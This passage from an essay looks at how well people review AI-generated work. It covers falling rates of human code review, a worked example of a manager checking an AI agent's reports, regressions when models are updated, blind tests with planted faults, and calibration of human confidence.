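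As the workforce grew, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 changes before the target.

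| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through with no human review. AI reviewed many of these instead, and the share of changes with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Since AI wrote most of the code by then, the two-reader calculation applies. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrates less accurate models when it marks their work, especially models from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

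*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and reports less human review among the heaviest users of automation. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. People reviewed less than 30% of changes from contributors who ran fleets of agents. But they had reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so automation can't explain the whole difference.

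At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise when human review fell. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If a large share of the new code had immediately broken the company's products, developers would have had to undo it.

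Slower or less visible damage might not appear in the figures. Developers undo a change only if it is faulty, somebody notices, and undoing it is easier than repairing it:

share undone = share faulty × chance of noticing × chance of undoing it

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, developers notice half of the faults, and they undo half of the changes in which they notice one. They then undo 1% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and the share of faults they notice falls from a half to a quarter, they still undo 1%. A company that reads less of its code could well notice fewer faults, so a steady share of undone changes doesn't show that the number of faults is steady. The figures also leave out security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to change in two years.

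The reassuring explanation may still be right. Before the target, reviewers already approved half of all changes without comment, and some of those reviews may have caught nothing. If so, the company lost little when people stopped doing them, and AI reviewers may even catch faults that hurried people would have missed. To find out, the company could ask experienced developers to closely examine a random sample of the changes that no human had reviewed.

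Reversals are even less informative in the logistics manager's work. A developer can often undo a change to a program in minutes, but a company that has closed a warehouse has given up the lease and lost the staff. If the manager used agents to approve twice as many closures and never reopened a site, every closure might have been right, or reopening might just have been too expensive to consider.

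## How a manager can test and retrain their judgement of AI

A manager who never reopens a closed site can work with an agent for years without finding out how well she judges it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, she should trust her intuition about the agent only if its reports contain regular cues and she gets prompt, clear feedback when she misreads them. Work with AI often meets neither condition, so she may need to arrange the feedback herself.

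Suppose the manager gives the agent one job a week that would take her seven hours. She spends two hours writing the request and checking the result, and 72% of the reports are sound, much as in Mollick's calculation in One Useful Thing. When she rejects a report, she does the work herself.

### Learning the cues

Practice seems to improve some kinds of judgement about AI output. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people read nonfiction articles in batches of 60 and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half came from publications such as the New York Times, and half were written by AI under the same headlines. Four people who never used language models for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also mistook about half of the human articles for AI. They did hardly better than guessing,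 though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often wrote with language models recognised 93% of the AI articles and misjudged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

Nobody had trained the five or told them which articles they had misjudged. They seem to have learned the cues just by working with AI text, including overused words, predictable sentence patterns and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. They didn't all learn the same cues. Only one noticed that more than 60% of the articles by GPT-4o mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah.

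Five readers is a small group, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer. People who edit and write copy may also have been unusually careful readers before they used AI. The poor results of the non-users are easier to generalise. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts and found that its readers could not tell AI from human writing either.

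The logistics manager already knows who wrote the report and needs to know whether it is accurate. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy. An article can sound like AI and still be correct, so skill at recognising AI prose may not help her notice that the report omits a lease penalty.

### When the model changes

One of the five expert readers treated informal language as a sign of a human author. This reader recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. The other four still recognised at least 90%. A new model can therefore make one person's cues unreliable without affecting a colleague's, and they won't know whose cues still work until they are tested.

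An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make its user's decisions worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a game in which players sorted objects into defective and sound ones with advice from an AI. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while declining it earned and lost nothing. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects, only where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on new kinds of object, they did worse than players whose AI had not changed, because they had to learn the pattern again.

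Suppose 28% of an agent's reports are faulty, and most of the faults involve leases. The manager knows this and catches 90% of the faulty reports, so she approves the other 10%, which are 2.8% of all reports (0.28 × 0.10). A new version gets leases right and only 20% of its reports are faulty, but the faults are in places she has learned to skim, so she catches only 30% of the faulty reports. The faulty reports she approves are now 14% of all reports (0.20 × 0.70), five times the earlier share. Bansal and colleagues' players found out after every object whether they had chosen well, so they could relearn quickly, but the manager might take years.

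New versions of language models introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested six updates of small, openly available models. Each update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. One question concerned a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who paid $15. The old model correctly put her weekly income at $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. In each of the five updates the study focused on, the new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old one had solved on one programming test.

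A manager might use the old version's confidence to predict where the new one will fail. This worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions, where the new failures tended to be on questions the old model had answered with low confidence. It worked much less well for programs, and on one of the two tests it was close to useless.

These models were small, and the newest was from 2025, but *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports the same problem in a more recent commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. It was better overall than version 3.1 at judging whether documents were relevant to a search, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. A company can look for such changes by keeping a file of past jobs with known answers and running them again on each new version. The manager would then at least know whether to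 keep checking the leases most closely.

### Feedback that never arrives

Users often don't react when an AI makes a mistake. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to review 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged problems in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes the AI gave a wrong answer in a fully confident tone and the user accepted it. In other cases, it answered a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer was plausible enough that neither the user nor the AI mentioned the mismatch.

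The 79% figure probably overstates how often people miss mistakes. Most of the conversations consisted of one request and one answer, so there was no reply in which the user could have complained. In longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. Some users may also have noticed the mistake and left without mentioning it. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the requests to newer models, they found far fewer failures. Most of these were still invisible, but no users could reply to the new answers. Their study is better evidence that developers can't rely on complaints than that users miss four out of five mistakes.

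Like the physicians testing a new drug, the manager limits the feedback she gets when she follows the AI's advice. She usually finds out whether a report was wrong only if she rejects it and does the work herself. Suppose 28 out of 100 reports are faulty, and she rejects 14 of them and no sound ones. Her judgement looks perfect to her because every report she rejected turned out to be faulty, but she has unknowingly approved the other 14 faulty reports.

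### Why poor review looks productive

The hours she saves won't reveal the problem either. Her results depend on her catch rate, *c*, and her false rejection rate, *f*. She always spends two hours on the request and the check, and another seven whenever she rejects a report, rightly or wrongly. Her expected time per job is:

2 + 7 × (0.28*c* + 0.72*f*)

Without the agent, each job would take her seven hours. The table compares four reviewers.

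| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Hours saved per job | Share of accepted reports that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Lenient | 50% | 0% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 1.7 | 5% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 28% |

A reviewer who makes no mistakes saves less time than a lenient one, and a reviewer who approves everything saves the most, so a company that ranked its managers by hours saved would put the worst reviewer at the top.

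How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much harm a fault would do. The strict reviewer spends about 2.3 more hours on each job than the lenient one, and approves a faulty report in about 3% of jobs, against 14% for the lenient reviewer. Her strictness is therefore worthwhile if an undetected fault would harm the company more than losing about 20 hours of work (2.3 ÷ 0.112). Closing the wrong warehouse would do far more harm than that, but the lenient reviewer would be the better person to check internal memos, where a fault may be only a clumsy paragraph.

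The formula assumes that she makes no mistakes when she does the work herself and that careful checking takes no longer than careless checking. The second assumption is doubtful. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on repairs. If good checking added an hour to each job, the perfect reviewer would save only two hours.

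The manager's impression of how much time AI saves her is also unreliable, so she would do better to record her hours. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. Using AI on just two tasks made their estimates worse, and they then used it more.

### A blind test

The manager's catch rate can only be measured if someone else knows where the faults are. A colleague could collect 50 of the agent's past reports, check them thoroughly and correct any mistakes, then plant a serious fault in 14 of them, matching the 28% in the example. The manager reviews all 50 in random order without knowing how many contain faults. She accepts or rejects each report, says what is wrong with those she rejects, and writes down how likely she thinks each verdict is to be right. Naming the fault matters because someone who rejected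 reports at random would also reject some of the faulty ones.

A planted fault is a better test if the rest of the document is changed to match it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which tests how well medical AI evaluations detect planted errors, includes an edit that shortens a course of treatment from three months to three weeks. It leaves in place an instruction for the doctor to review the patient at three months, so a checker rejects the edit as incomplete. Similarly, if the colleague cuts the lease penalty from $400,000 to $40,000 but leaves the total unchanged, the manager may notice that the sum is wrong without knowing anything about leases, and the test would then overstate her judgement.

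Suppose she catches 10 of the 14 faults, or 71%. With so few faults, luck matters a great deal, and the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from roughly 45% to 88%. She might normally miss anywhere from an eighth to half of all faults. With four times as many faults and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 82%. If she repeats the original test a few months later and catches 12 of 14, the improvement could easily be chance.

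Suppose she also rejects 4 of the 36 sound reports. She has then rejected 14 reports, as many as the perfect reviewer would, and would save the same 3.0 hours per job. But 4 of the 36 reports she accepted, or one in nine, are faulty, and her timesheets would not show this.

At nearly two hours a report, a test of 50 reports would take her more than two working weeks. She could review single pages instead, but a fault is easier to find on one page than in twelve. Her colleague could also slip the altered reports into her normal work, so that knowing she is being tested doesn't make her unusually careful. But at one altered report a week, the 14 faults would take over three months, and the developer might replace the model before she finished.

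She also can't learn much from the test about rare, severe faults. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake in one report out of 500, there is about a 10% chance that 50 ordinary reports will contain an example. Her colleague could plant one, but catching it once would be weak evidence that she would catch the next. The colleague also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. If they don't know that closing a site of that size requires notice to the local authority, they won't realise that the report should have mentioned it.

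Redoing some accepted work can expose faults that nobody thought to plant. If the company chose one in ten of her accepted reports at random and had somebody redo them from scratch, her saving would fall from 3.0 hours to about 2.5. The second person should have a different background, or both people may overlook the same fault. With one report a week, this yields only about four checks a year, so a company would need to pool results from several managers to learn much.

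### Retraining confidence

She can also use the probabilities she wrote down to check whether she was overconfident. She gave the right verdict on 42 of the 50 reports, or 84%. If she was 95% sure on average, she was overconfident by 11 percentage points.

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024, published in *Management Science* in 2026), Caplin, Deming and colleagues used the same measure of calibration to study who gains from an AI's help. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate next to half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. Nobody received feedback.

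AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65%. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew it gained almost 10 points, while the estimates imply a gain of roughly 3 points for able people with poor calibration. When working alone, about 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 points above average accuracy. More confident people lost out mainly when the AI was right, and less confident people mainly when it was wrong.

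Caplin and colleagues found that the AI narrowed the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of performance by 34%. In their simulation, it would have narrowed the gap by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The least able participants had the most to gain from the AI but also tended to misjudge themselves most.

In this task, however, self-knowledge mostly meant knowing when to defer to the AI. The AI was better than about 94% of the people working alone, and 68% of those who had its help would have done better by copying it. The logistics manager may well know more about leases than the agent does, so she also needs to know when to overrule it. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's help but not people's calibration, so well-calibrated people may have had other advantages.

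Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Help from an AI raised their accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more than others of similar accuracy, which is as much as the average gain. The link between calibration and gain was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration by comparing confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. The study makes it more plausible that self-knowledge helps professionals too, but the effect may be small.

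People can probably learn to be better calibrated. In INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), Martin says calibration is a skill that even short training improves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers calibrated some participants' confidence. Those participants were less likely to rely on AI inappropriately, and when they disagreed with it, they more often chose the more confident answer. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, while an uncalibrated group's were not.

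Seeing the results may not be enough to improve a manager's calibration. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more faults after feedback but did not become better calibrated, though they had seen the results of only three tasks. A manager who compares her stated confidence with her results on 50 reports has much more evidence, and she can check whether she was right more often when she was more confident.

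She also has to avoid judging the agent on one kind of work by its record on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI whose accuracy differed across grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, they adjusted their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified.

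Suppose the manager initially believes that 90% of the agent's reports are sound, as firmly as if she had checked ten and found nine sound. She then checks 50 more and finds 36 sound. Her estimate should fall to 75% (45 out of 60), but if she moves only half as far as she should, she will still believe that about 82% are sound. Keeping a written tally for each kind of work would correct her estimate, as long as she starts a new tally when the model changes.
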